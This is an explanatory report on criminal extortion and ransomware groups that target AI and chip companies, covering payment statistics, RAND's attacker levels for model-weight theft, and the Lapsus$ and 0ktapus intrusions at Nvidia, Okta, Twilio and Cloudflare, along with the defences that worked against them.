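# Extortion crews and ransomware groups as threats to AI and chip companies

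## Criminal extortion groups and what AI and chip companies hold

Extortion crews and ransomware groups are criminal organisations that break into companies' computer systems and demand money to undo the harm or refrain from doing more. Since 2022 they have broken into several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) or design the chips it runs on, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Mistral, and into suppliers of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. The best-known groups are Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters. These groups are better organised than lone amateurs, but they lack the staff, money and legal protection of a state intelligence service.

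### Encrypting files and threatening to publish them

The older way to extort a company is to lock it out of its files with ransomware, a program that encrypts them, and offer to sell the key. The second way is to copy the files and threaten to publish them, usually on a leak site, where a group names its victims and posts what it took. Many groups do both to the same victim. Extortion crews, unlike ransomware groups, rely on the theft and often encrypt nothing.

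A company can recover encrypted data by restoring it from a backup. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Of those whose data was encrypted, 66% used backups to get it back, up from 54% a year earlier. But backups don't stop attackers from publishing stolen data. In an interview for ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), a specialist at Coveware, a company that victims hire to handle ransomware incidents, said that attackers began to steal data as well because they saw that victims could restore their files.

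Extortion by data theft alone was still new in early 2021, when a group called CL0P tried it on a large scale. According to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), the group would buy a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the vendor) in a widely used file-transfer or storage product, copy files from as many customers as possible before anyone noticed, and then extort each customer separately. The first campaign, against users of the Accellion product, reached more than 100 organisations. Coveware estimates that nearly a quarter of them paid and that CL0P earned tens of millions of dollars.

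Counts disagree on how far extortion has shifted from encrypting data to stealing it. The security company Rubrik examined 2,931 incidents from 2026 for which public reports described the method of extortion. It found theft in 67% and encryption in 45%, with some overlap, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Recovery Takes 20 Days for the Typical Victim, Report Finds* (2026). Sophos found encryption in 56% of attacks and extortion without encryption in only 2%. Differences between the samples probably account for much of the gap. Sophos asked organisations whether ransomware had hit them, and a company that lost a copy of its data but kept working may well answer no. Public reports are likely to over-represent victims whom criminals have named on a leak site.

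Fewer victims also pay when criminals only steal data. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (Coveware, 2026) reports that 15% of Coveware's clients in this position paid in the second quarter of 2026, a historic low. Victims have learned that they cannot check whether a thief has deleted their data. When police took down the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid for their deletion, but a second criminal group then turned out to have samples.

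However, the average payment among Coveware's clients rose by 176% in the same quarter, to $1.88 million, chiefly because a group called Silent Ransom had stolen confidential legal records from prominent law firms. A few victims with very sensitive files paid large sums, while most others refused to pay. AI developers and chip designers also hold files whose value depends on secrecy, so they may be more like these law firms than like the average victim.

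### Who does what, and how they get in

Several parties often share the work of one attack. Under ransomware-as-a-service, an operator supplies the encrypting software and the leak site, while affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Some affiliates break into networks themselves, and others buy access from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks in and sells the access. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in cryptocurrency to such brokers in 2025 (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). That is about 1.7% of what the company traced to ransomware groups, and some of the $14 million came from other brokers or from criminals with aims other than ransomware.

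Because affiliates can change operators, a group's name is a weak guide to the people behind an attack. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point for the third quarter of 2026. Attackers claimed 2,830 victims that quarter, a record, under 117 names, 42 of them used to claim a victim for the first time. Attackers can also use another group's name. In September 2026, someone calling themselves ShinyHunters defaced CL0P's leak site, and researchers questioned whether a rival had borrowed the name.

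Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes two kinds of extortion. Ransomware-as-a-service groups attack medium-sized companies in bulk and at low cost, while other attackers mount expensive, targeted intrusions against large enterprises. The leading AI and chip companies mostly face targeted intrusions, although their smaller suppliers are exposed to the bulk attacks.

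Targeted intrusions usually begin with an employee's login. Companies protect logins with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code, a phone prompt or a hardware key. Attackers have several ways around it:

- SIM swapping: the attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to the attacker's SIM card, so that calls and text codes arrive there.
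- MFA fatigue: the attacker, who already has the password, sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one.
- Help-desk impersonation: the attacker telephones the company's IT support, poses as an employee and asks for a new password or login device.

The passwords often come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions from an infected computer. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, described the market for stolen credentials in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). It concluded that the common forms of multi-factor authentication (MFA) were inadequate for most organisations, and singled out codes sent by text or voice call. Organisations that used an app or a physical token resisted attacks better. Sophos found that 97% of victims attacked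 with stolen credentials had some form of MFA switched on. Many of those companies may have left some systems uncovered, so the figure doesn't show that MFA is useless, but having some form of it is little evidence of how well a company can resist an attack.

### What victims pay

Nobody has a full record of ransoms, because many victims don't disclose them. Each published figure is based on partial data, and the data differ too much between sources for the figures to be combined.

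Chainalysis counts payments that reach cryptocurrency wallets it has linked to criminals. It collects the addresses from ransom notes, dark-web posts and firms that help victims, according to the security training organisation SANS. Its totals grow as it identifies more wallets, so its estimate for 2024 has risen from an initial $813 million to $892 million. For 2025 it has found $820 million so far and expects the total to approach or pass $900 million. The US Treasury bases its total on reports that financial institutions file under the Bank Secrecy Act. That total fell from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026), and presumably misses unreported payments.

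Coveware bases its figures for payment rates and typical amounts on its own clients, and Sophos uses its survey. *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Sophos's separate results for larger companies.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $820 million, likely to rise | 2025 | Traced cryptocurrency payments (Chainalysis) |
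| Total paid | $734 million | 2024 | Reports to the US Treasury (Atlanta Fed) |
| Share of victims who paid | about 28% | 2025 | Estimate by Chainalysis |
| Share of victims who paid | 19% | April–June 2026 | Coveware's clients (ASCII.jp) |
| Share of victims who paid | under 25% | July–September 2026 | Coveware figure (Help Net Security) |
| Share who paid, among those with encrypted data | 48% | Survey, January–March 2026 | 1,214 organisations (Sophos) |
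| Median payment | $59,556 | 2025 | Traced cryptocurrency payments (Chainalysis) |
| Median payment | $400,000 | July–September 2026 | Coveware figure (Help Net Security) |
| Median payment | $769,000 | Survey, January–March 2026 | 530 organisations that paid (Sophos) |
| Median payment, large companies | $1.54 million | Published December 2026 | Sophos survey (Help Net Security) |

The 48% in Sophos's survey covers only organisations whose files the attackers had encrypted. These victims are under the most pressure to pay, which would make the rate higher than the others. Chainalysis attributes its low rate to a 50% rise in claimed victims, but it concedes that some claims on leak sites are false or recycled, which would make the share of payers look smaller than it is. Coveware's medians swing widely from one quarter to the next (from $150,000 to $400,000 during 2026), so a single quarter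 is weak evidence of a trend.

For an AI or chip company, the most relevant figures are Sophos's ransom demands by victim revenue. Organisations with revenue under $50 million faced a median demand of about $140,000. For those with revenue above $5 billion, the median demand was $5.7 million, and the 39 that paid and disclosed the amount also paid a median of $5.7 million. Sophos infers that attackers study a victim's finances before setting a demand.

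### What AI and chip companies have to lose

An AI developer's most expensive asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, which are stored in files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the weights. A criminal could threaten to release the weights unless the developer pays a ransom, try to sell them, or use the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

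Training code and architecture are easier to steal than the weights because they are much smaller and many more employees need to see them. A developer might pay a criminal to keep them private because a competitor could learn from them. Code can also contain passwords or reveal flaws that help with a further attack. RAND points out that much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, and a thief gains little from material that anyone can collect. A thief could gain more from data that a developer has commissioned from specialists, and from the personal details of the people who produced it.

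Criminals can also threaten to publish stolen chip designs. The designs are harder to sell because few buyers could manufacture an advanced chip from them, though a buyer might study them for ideas or security flaws. A company uses a signing key to mark its drivers and updates as genuine, and computers accept software that carries the mark. A criminal who holds the key can pass malware off as the company's own product, or sell that ability to others.

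An attacker who steals customer files can threaten both the company and its customers. A chip manufacturer holds its clients' designs, and an AI company holds its users' conversations and uploaded documents. Providers of software services were the most frequent victims among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026, at 17.2% of cases. Coveware attributes their appeal to customer data, credentials and the downstream disruption an attack causes.

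An attacker can extort a chip plant or equipment maker without stealing anything, because the company loses money for every hour its systems are down. Encrypting those systems therefore remains an effective tactic. In the car industry, the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover halted production in several countries and did an estimated £1.9 billion of economic damage, according to Chainalysis. Attackers can also block a company's computing capacity or use it themselves. A criminal with access to its AI chips or cloud accounts could mine cryptocurrency, resell the access, or run a stolen model at the company's expense.

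### RAND's five levels of attacker

In May 2024, RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, published a study to help AI developers decide whom they need to defend against. It sorts attacks on model weights into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. RAND's description of each level gives roughly the maximum strength of the attacks in that level.

| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
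|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
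| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

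RAND places many world-renowned criminal hacker groups at OC3, but it places capable groups at OC2 when their attacks are untargeted or low priority, so the same group can fall at either level. A crew that uses one telephone script on a long list of cloud customers is running something close to an OC2 operation, and would reach OC3 if it spent months on a single AI developer.

Lapsus$ is hard to place on RAND's scale. The Cyber Safety Review Board described it as a loose group that included several juveniles, used no novel zero-days, and rarely followed up on its demands. The Board contrasted it with well-resourced crime syndicates. Lapsus$ seems to fall short of OC3 in headcount and professional experience, yet it got into some of the best-defended companies in the world. Budget doesn't clearly separate criminal groups from OC3 either, since a single ransom of $5.7 million would pay for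 five operations at RAND's OC3 ceiling. Criminal groups more likely lack the willingness to keep ten experienced people on one target for months when easier victims are available.

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher who decides to steal. They have far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but they already have access that a syndicate must work to get. RAND groups the two because a robust defense against either takes a similar level of investment, though the specific measures only partly overlap. Limits on what an employee can copy help against both, since they also restrict an outsider who has taken over that employee's account, for example through help-desk impersonation.

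Each attacker level has a matching security level. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3) can likely thwart OC3 attackers, which are cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and RAND's recommended measures for SL3 combine those needed against both threats. The level below, SL2, does not account for insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible 38 methods of attack were for each level of attacker. The published scores are rough averages of those ratings. RAND looked for real cases of each method and set aside opinions that known cases contradicted, but it did not count how often attackers of each level try or succeed. The experts agreed more closely about OC1 to OC3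 than about states, which lends some support to where RAND placed criminal groups. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

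## Lapsus$ against Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft and Okta

Lapsus$ operated under that name from late 2021 until September 2022. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mostly in the United Kingdom and Brazil. The Board received no evidence that any state backed the group. Lapsus$ first attacked South American targets. In December 2021 it broke into Brazil's health ministry and, according to press reports and claims that the Board collected, deleted the country's database of COVID-19 vaccinations. In early 2022 it moved on to well-known technology companies.

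Lapsus$ ran a public Telegram channel where tens of thousands of followers read its announcements, saw its offers to company insiders and voted on whom it should attack next. As a result, more is publicly known about what Lapsus$ claimed than about what its victims found.

### Nvidia

Nvidia designs the graphics chips on which developers train most large AI models. It became aware of an intrusion on 23 February 2022. Three days later, Lapsus$ announced the theft on Telegram. *Nvidia breached by attackers who seem shocked by hack-back*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2022), reproduces the group's posts. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken almost a terabyte of confidential data. It promised not to leak the data if Nvidia emailed the group within the week and paid an unspecified fee.

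By 28 February Lapsus$ had a new demand, that Nvidia remove Lite Hash Rate, a limiter on some of its graphics cards that makes them worse at mining cryptocurrency without affecting their gaming performance. If Nvidia refused, the group threatened to publish the company's hardware data. On 1 March it posted links to the first part of the files, according to IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. It also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers (the software through which a computer controls the card) permanently open source for Windows, macOS and Linux. Otherwise, Lapsus$ would publish everything it held on Nvidia's current and future flagship cards.

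Nvidia then confirmed part of the story, telling IT Pro that the attacker had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to leak them. It said it had found no evidence of ransomware and expected no disruption to its business. Nvidia's account fits the group's usual practice of stealing and sometimes deleting data without encrypting it, although an unnamed source had earlier told Bloomberg that the incident looked like a ransomware attack. Nvidia did not explain in the statement how the attackers had got in or how long they had stayed.

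According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of Nvidia's data and published about 150 gigabytes, so outsiders could examine roughly 15% of what it claimed. Nvidia did not confirm the terabyte. The stolen credentials included password hashes, scrambled forms of passwords from which an attacker can often recover the weaker ones. The Board leaves most victims unnamed, but its footnotes cite press reports that identify them. According to one headline cited there, Lapsus$ exposed the data of 71,000 employees.

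The group also said it held source code for the mining limiter. It declined to release a finished bypass, saying a faulty one might ruin people's cards, and suggested that any competent developer could build one from the leaked files. It also offered to sell a bypass. According to the Board, the price was $1 million plus a share of the proceeds, and nobody has established whether anyone bought it. The Board describes the extortion attempt as a failure, so Nvidia evidently did not give in.

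In its posts of 26 February, Lapsus$ said that Nvidia had retaliated by connecting to the group's machine and encrypting the drives, and that the group had kept a backup. Dissent noted that Nvidia had not confirmed any retaliation, and the only evidence is the group's word. Lapsus$ could have mistaken ordinary device management for a counter-attack. Microsoft (2022) found that the group typically connected its own computer to a victim's private network, and in some cases registered that computer with the company to satisfy its access rules. Companies can often lock or wipe a registered device remotely, and Nvidia's staff could have done this to a machine they didn't recognise.

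The most lasting harm came from the leak of two code-signing certificates that Nvidia used to mark its software as genuine. By mid-March 2022 criminals had used them to sign files that contained malware. The Board also describes attackers who signed malicious drivers with certificates stolen from another, unnamed victim and used the drivers to switch off security software. Drivers run with very high privileges, so a trusted signature on one is very useful to an intruder. Once Lapsus$ had published Nvidia's certificates, any criminal could use them, even if Nvidia had then paid.

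### Samsung and Microsoft

On 4 March the press reported that Lapsus$ had next released 190 gigabytes of what it said was Samsung source code. Within days Samsung confirmed a breach involving source code for its Galaxy devices and said the attackers had not taken customers' or employees' personal information. It did not say how they got in or how long they had access, and it did not later publish a fuller account to check the first one against.

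In the week of 20 March, Lapsus$ posted about 37 gigabytes of source code that it said came from more than 250 Microsoft projects. Microsoft said on 22 March that the group had compromised a single account with limited access and taken portions of source code, but no customer code or data. The company did not disclose how much code was taken or how long the group had access, but said the method resembled those it had seen Lapsus$ use elsewhere.

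Lapsus$ usually got in through an employee's account. The group bought passwords and login sessions on criminal forums or stole them with an infostealer. It also broke into employees' personal email accounts, since people often use a private address or phone number to recover a work password. When it phoned a help desk, the caller sounded like a native English speaker and had answers to common security questions ready. Once inside, the group searched code repositories, chat channels and internal documents for passwords to accounts with greater access. In some cases it took sole control of a victim's cloud systems by removing every other administrator.

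Lapsus$ lost its access to Microsoft because it boasted about the break-in while the theft was still going on. Microsoft was already investigating the compromised account, and the announcement prompted its staff to step in. The response team's speed clearly mattered, but the group would have had more time if it had kept quiet.

Microsoft argued that the loss of source code did not raise the risk to its products, because it does not rely on keeping the code secret. That is reasonable for a company whose software millions of people already have and can examine. The same argument wouldn't help an AI developer whose model weights were stolen, since much of their value comes from nobody else having a copy.

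### Okta and its support contractor

Okta sells single sign-on, which gives users access to many of a company's applications with one login. An intruder with enough access inside Okta could in principle get into its customers' systems too. Malwarebytes' *Okta admits 366 customers may have been impacted by LAPSUS$ breach* (2022) recounts that Lapsus$ posted screenshots of Okta's internal systems on 22 March 2022 and claimed to have administrator access. The group denied taking any of Okta's databases and said it was interested only in Okta's customers.

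The intrusion was two months old when the screenshots appeared, and Okta (2022) published a timeline the next day. Okta used outside firms for customer support, including Sykes, which the outsourcing company Sitel had acquired in September 2021. On 20 January 2022 Okta's security team received an alert that someone in a new location had tried to add a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the MFA prompt, so the attempt failed. Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert and told Sitel, which hired a forensic firm.

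Little then happened in public. The forensic firm finished its investigation on 28 February and dated its report 10 March. Okta received a summary on 17 March and the complete report on 22 March, nine hours after Lapsus$ had posted the screenshots. The summary had not included the screenshots, which came from a Sitel support engineer's computer. The attacker had been controlling the computer remotely while it was logged in to Okta. Okta compared this to a stranger using a laptop that its owner had left open in a coffee shop.

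Okta's public account changed several times:

| Date | What Okta said | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2022, first statement | The service had not been breached; an attempt on a contractor's account in January was unsuccessful | None mentioned |
| 22 March, hours later | Some customers' data might have been viewed or acted upon | About 2.5% |
| 23 March | Attackers had access to Sitel's systems from 16 to 21 January | At most 366 |
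| 19 April, final account | Attackers controlled one workstation for 25 minutes on 21 January | Two |

In the first statement, *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2022), also told customers that they did not need to take any action. The Stack pointed out how soon the admission about 2.5% of customers followed. To reach its worst-case figure of 366 customers, Okta went through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened over the five days through SuperUser, an internal support tool. Most of that activity was presumably ordinary support work, so the figure was an upper limit.

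The count of two came from a second forensic firm, which Okta hired but did not name. In its final account, Okta (2022) reported that the attacker had opened two customers' accounts in SuperUser and seen some further information in the chat program Slack and the issue tracker Jira. Okta said the attacker had not managed to change any settings, reset any passwords or MFA devices, or log in directly to any Okta account. It gave the firm's full report to the 366 customers it had first thought affected but not to the public, which has only Okta's summary of a study it paid for. Those customers had good reason to be sceptical, however, and could check the finding against their own logs.

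The final account of the breach's scale is closer to Okta's first statement than to the estimate in between. But the first statement wrongly described only a failed attempt on an account, when the attacker had also controlled a computer on which the engineer was already logged in. MFA stopped the attempted login but did not protect the open session. Okta's claim that its "service" was not breached depends on treating a contractor's machine as outside the service, a distinction that would have mattered little to the two affected customers.

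Okta also stressed that its support engineers had limited access. They couldn't create or delete users or download customer databases. They could trigger a password reset but not choose the new password, so an attacker would also need access to the user's email account. This protection was weaker against Lapsus$, which regularly took over employees' email accounts and phone numbers. In this case, the forensic firm found that no reset had gone through.

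Okta's delay in telling customers drew as much criticism as the breach. *Okta's response to Lapsus$'s claimed hack has people asking* (Dissent, 2022) reported complaints that Okta had known something in January and kept it from customers. Two days later, Okta conceded in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) that it had "made an error". It said that in January it had known only of an attempted account takeover, and that it should have pressed Sitel harder for information. Okta ended its relationship with Sitel on 26 March.

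After the breach, Okta decided to directly manage every outside device that accessed its support tools, so that it could learn what an intruder had done without waiting for a contractor's report. It restricted what engineers could see in SuperUser and let customers see in their own logs when someone had used the tool on their account. It also required its support contractors to adopt "zero trust" systems, which check every request for access, even from inside the network.

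### What the Review Board found

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board published its study of the campaign in July 2023. It drew on interviews and written answers from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, including victims, security companies and police, and on about 130 public sources. The Board could not compel evidence, and some known victims declined to take part. Because members moved between groups and experts disagreed about what to call them, the Board studied Lapsus$ together with several similar groups and did not try to determine which attacks Lapsus$ itself had carried out. Many of its findings are about this wider set of groups.

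Lapsus$ exploited people more often than software flaws, and the flaws it did use were already known and had fixes available. One security company estimated that 40–60% of the group's break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system where many companies keep their user accounts. Victims had also left credentials where an intruder could find them, such as administrator passwords in a spreadsheet and cloud access keys in Slack. The Cyber Safety Review Board cites press coverage of the Okta case for both examples.

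Attackers also paid insiders. Lapsus$ advertised for employees who would sell their credentials and approve the MFA prompt, and it offered up to $20,000 a week for access at phone companies, which it could use to carry out SIM swaps. The Board heard of other criminals paying shop staff $500 to $1,000 for a fraudulent swap. RAND's scale of attackers lists criminal syndicates and insiders as separate threats at the same level, but bribery combines them when a syndicate plans and funds an attack and an employee provides the access.

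Lapsus$ members and others also sent fake emergency requests to phone and internet companies. US law allows these companies to hand over user data without a court order when the authorities report an immediate danger to life. The attackers posed as police officers, sometimes writing from police email accounts that criminals had taken over, and asked for information about people they wanted to target. They could use this information to get into a target's online accounts and extort the target over private photographs. One researcher told the Board that attackers had sent such requests from at least 112 internet domains, some belonging to police forces. The companies have no standard procedure for handling the requests and often cannot check who sent them.

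The attackers also interfered with their victims' response. Lapsus$ members joined calls where staff were discussing the breach, and in one case took over a shared screen and deleted systems while the victim watched. Loosely connected attackers published investigators' personal details and made false emergency calls that sent armed police to their homes.

Several defences worked against Lapsus$. The Board judged login devices that follow the FIDO2 standard, such as hardware security keys, to be the most resilient form of MFA. Number matching, which requires the user to type a number shown during the login, was better than a prompt the user can approve with one tap. When Lapsus$ got into a US phone company's systems and tried to take over numbers belonging to FBI and Defense Department staff, extra protections on those accounts stopped it. Organisations also did better if they spotted odd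 account activity quickly, had rehearsed their response, and had a separate channel for discussing it. Expensive security software on employees' computers did not protect against someone who talked an employee into handing over access.

The Board based these judgements on interviews and did not count how many attacks each defence faced or stopped. The organisations that agreed to talk may also have been the ones that fared better. Its ranking of login methods is still plausible, because an attacker can use a SIM swap to intercept a code sent by text message but not to obtain a physical key.

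The Board's main recommendation was to do away with passwords. It wanted technology companies to build FIDO2 logins into their products by default and to start moving away from login codes sent by text or voice call immediately. It also wanted organisations to require a fresh, phishing-resistant login for each sensitive action, such as opening a confidential customer record or gaining administrator rights. That requirement would have been relevant at Okta, where the attacker took over a session that was already open. The Board also proposed that websites replace login cookies (the files that keep a user signed in) as often as every hour, so that stolen ones soon stop working.

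The Board asked phone companies to let customers lock their numbers against SIM swaps, to check identity strictly by default, and to impose a delay of up to 24 hours on customers who couldn't prove their identity. It said US regulators should regularly collect figures on fraudulent swaps and penalise carriers with lax controls. It also said companies that outsource support should write security duties into their contracts, because most existing contracts left each party's responsibilities unclear. Because several of the attackers were minors, the Board urged Congress to consider funding programmes that steer young people away from cybercrime. Britain and the Netherlands already ran such programmes, but the United States did not.

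### Money, fame and the mining limiter

Lapsus$ said publicly that it only wanted money, but the FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence that anyone had paid the group a ransom, and that it did not know of the group selling any stolen data. The FBI acknowledged that some victims might have paid without telling the police, and other experts told the Board that some had paid. The group pursued its demands haphazardly. One victim received several demands with different amounts and deadlines. A technology company whose executives ignored the group's emails suffered no further consequences. Microsoft found that Lapsus$ sometimes leaked a victim's data without demanding anything.

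Some members probably made money in other ways. The group's earliest known attacks emptied cryptocurrency accounts, which brought in money immediately and without negotiation. Researchers who spoke to the Board also suggested fame, amusement and ideology as motives. Publicly humiliating a famous company raised the group's standing among other criminals, and some of its chat messages fiercely opposed Brazil's pandemic policies, which might explain the attack on the health ministry. The Board could not tell whether different members had different motives.

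Most of these motives appear in the Nvidia case. Lapsus$ presented its attack on the mining limiter as a service to gamers and cryptocurrency miners, but it also tried to sell a bypass for $1 million. These plans conflicted because nobody would pay for a bypass if Nvidia removed the limiter. The group also demanded open-source drivers, which had no obvious buyer, so this demand looks more like a bid for approval from its followers. This suggests that the members were improvising and perhaps disagreed with each other.

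Such demands are also hard to meet. A company can pay a ransom quietly, but changing a product that millions of people use would show everyone that the threat had worked. A company that has published its driver code also can't make it secret again. The extortionists gain little cash if the victim complies. An attacker who wants publicity may therefore be easier to refuse than one who wants money, but also harder to buy off, because leaking the files brings the attention the attacker wants.

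### Arrests and the London trial

City of London Police announced seven arrests in connection with Lapsus$ on 24 March 2022, two days after the Okta screenshots appeared. Five days later the group declared itself "back from vacation" and showed data from a new victim. The press soon identified the victim as the software company Globant, which confirmed a breach after Lapsus$ leaked 70 gigabytes of source code and documents, and administrator passwords. On 1 April the police charged two juveniles.

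The attacks continued after the group's public channel went quieter. In September 2022 researchers linked Lapsus$ to intrusions at the ride-hailing company Uber and at Rockstar Games, where the attacker leaked videos of the unreleased game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. British police arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire on 22 September, and Brazilian police arrested another suspected member on 19 October. The FBI saw no further Lapsus$ activity after September and thought the arrests were the likely reason. The Board cautioned that members could have joined other groups or taken a new name, and that the lighter penalties for minors might not deter them from offending again.

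Two teenagers went on trial at Southwark Crown Court in London in the summer of 2023 over attacks that included the Nvidia hack. Psychiatrists had judged the older, Arion Kurtaj, then 18, unfit to stand trial, so the jury had to decide only whether he had committed the acts, not whether he had criminal intent. In August it found that he had committed them. He had carried out the Rockstar attack while on bail over the Nvidia hack. The police had placed him in a hotel and taken away his laptop, but the court heard that he used a mobile phone, the room's television and an Amazon Fire Stick. The jury convicted the second defendant, a 17-year-old whom the press could not name because of his age. In December 2023 the judge sent Kurtaj to a secure hospital indefinitely and gave the younger defendant an 18-month youth rehabilitation order.

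## The 2022 phishing campaign that broke into Twilio and failed at Cloudflare

In 2022, while Lapsus$ was still active, other attackers sent text messages directing employees of more than a hundred organisations to fake login pages. Two of the targets were Twilio, whose service companies use to send texts and make calls from their own software, and Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites. Employees at both companies entered their passwords on the fake pages. The attackers got into Twilio's internal systems but failed at Cloudflare, where every login also required a hardware security key. Both companies published detailed reports of what happened.

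### The scale of the campaign

The main count of stolen logins comes from *0ktapus campaign*, a report by the Singapore-based security company Group-IB. It traced the attacks back to at least March 2022 and named them after Okta, because the fake pages imitated the targets' Okta login screens. The attackers used 169 web addresses for these pages. Each stolen login went to a Telegram channel, and Group-IB analysed the records. It found 9,931 sets of credentials, of which 5,441 included an MFA code. It linked the records to 136 organisations, 114 of them in the United States, and most of these provided IT, software development or cloud services. Tyler Buchanan, one of the people behind the campaign, later pleaded guilty.

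These figures show how many people the attackers fooled, but not how many companies they broke into, since Group-IB's list of victims includes Cloudflare, where the attack failed. In more than half of the records, the employee also gave away an MFA code.

Nobody has established how the attackers matched so many employees to their phone numbers. Group-IB noticed that the attackers had first targeted mobile operators and other telecommunications companies, and suggested that they might have collected the numbers there. Cloudflare searched the access logs of its staff directory and found no sign of a break-in.

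### Twilio and Cloudflare compared

According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former employees in mid-July. They posed as the IT department and typically said that a password had expired or a schedule had changed. Some employees followed the link in the texts and entered their credentials, which the attackers used to open internal administrative tools. Twilio learned of the intrusion on 4 August and announced it on 7 August, but unauthorised activity continued until 9 August.

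Twilio's count of affected customers, out of more than 270,000, rose from about 125 on 10 August to 163 two weeks later and 209 in its final update in October. Twilio found no evidence that the attackers had obtained customers' passwords or the credentials that customers' software uses to access Twilio. The attackers also got into the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for generating login codes, and registered additional devices to those accounts. An added device may be able to generate the account owner's codes for other services.

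The same attackers had probably broken into Twilio once before. On 29 June, someone tricked an employee over the phone into giving up credentials and used them to view contact information for a small number of customers. Twilio removed the intruder within 12 hours but connected the two incidents only later, during its investigation.

On 20 July, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received texts on their work and personal phones in less than a minute, as did some of their relatives, Cloudflare (2022) reported. The attackers had registered the fake site's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it. Three employees entered their passwords. The attackers tried to log in with them, and Cloudflare recorded attempts that had the correct password but lacked the hardware key. The company had accepted only phishing-resistant second factors since February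 2021, as Cloudflare (2022) explained in a separate post.

Cloudflare also responded quickly. Employees began to report the messages within about a minute, and two minutes later the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site. The hosting provider took the site down 36 minutes after the first reports, and Cloudflare reset the three passwords 11 minutes after that. But an attacker can relay a login in seconds, so this response would probably have come too late if the employees had used codes to log in.

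This comparison covers only two companies, and they differed in more than their login methods. Twilio did not disclose how many employees had entered credentials or which second factor they used at the time. Cloudflare sells some of the security products it credits in its report, though it buys its hardware keys from other companies. The best evidence that the keys worked is the failed logins at Cloudflare, because the attackers had working passwords and had completed every earlier step. Twilio evidently reached a similar view, since it gave FIDO2 keys to all employees after the breach.

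### Why attackers can relay a code but not a signature

A one-time code proves only that the person entering it knows it. The login page can't tell whether that person is the employee or someone to whom the employee has just given the code. After analysing the fake page, Cloudflare described how the attackers presumably used it:

1. The employee enters a username and password on the fake page, which immediately forwards them to the attackers through Telegram.
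2. The attackers enter both on the company's real login page, which asks for a code.
3. The employee receives the code by text or reads it from an app, and enters it on the fake page, which forwards it as well.
4. The attackers enter the code on the real page before it expires.

A prompt on the employee's phone has the same weakness. The attackers' login attempt triggers the prompt, and an employee who is trying to log in at that moment expects it and approves it. Number matching doesn't solve the problem, because the attackers can copy the number from the real page to the fake one.

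A hardware key produces a digital signature instead of a code. When an employee registers the device with a website, the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside the device, and the website stores the public key. At each login, the website sends a new random number, called a challenge. The browser adds the address of the page it is displaying, and the device signs both with the private key. The website uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and covers the challenge it sent and its own address.

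On a fake page, the browser gives the device the fake address. The device has no private key for that address, so it can't sign the login. Even if it produced a signature, the real website would reject it for containing the wrong address, and the attackers couldn't change the address without invalidating the signature. They couldn't reuse an old signature either, because each login has a new challenge. Cloudflare calls this link to the address "origin binding". It protects employees even when they don't notice that a page is fake, which happened to three people at Cloudflare.

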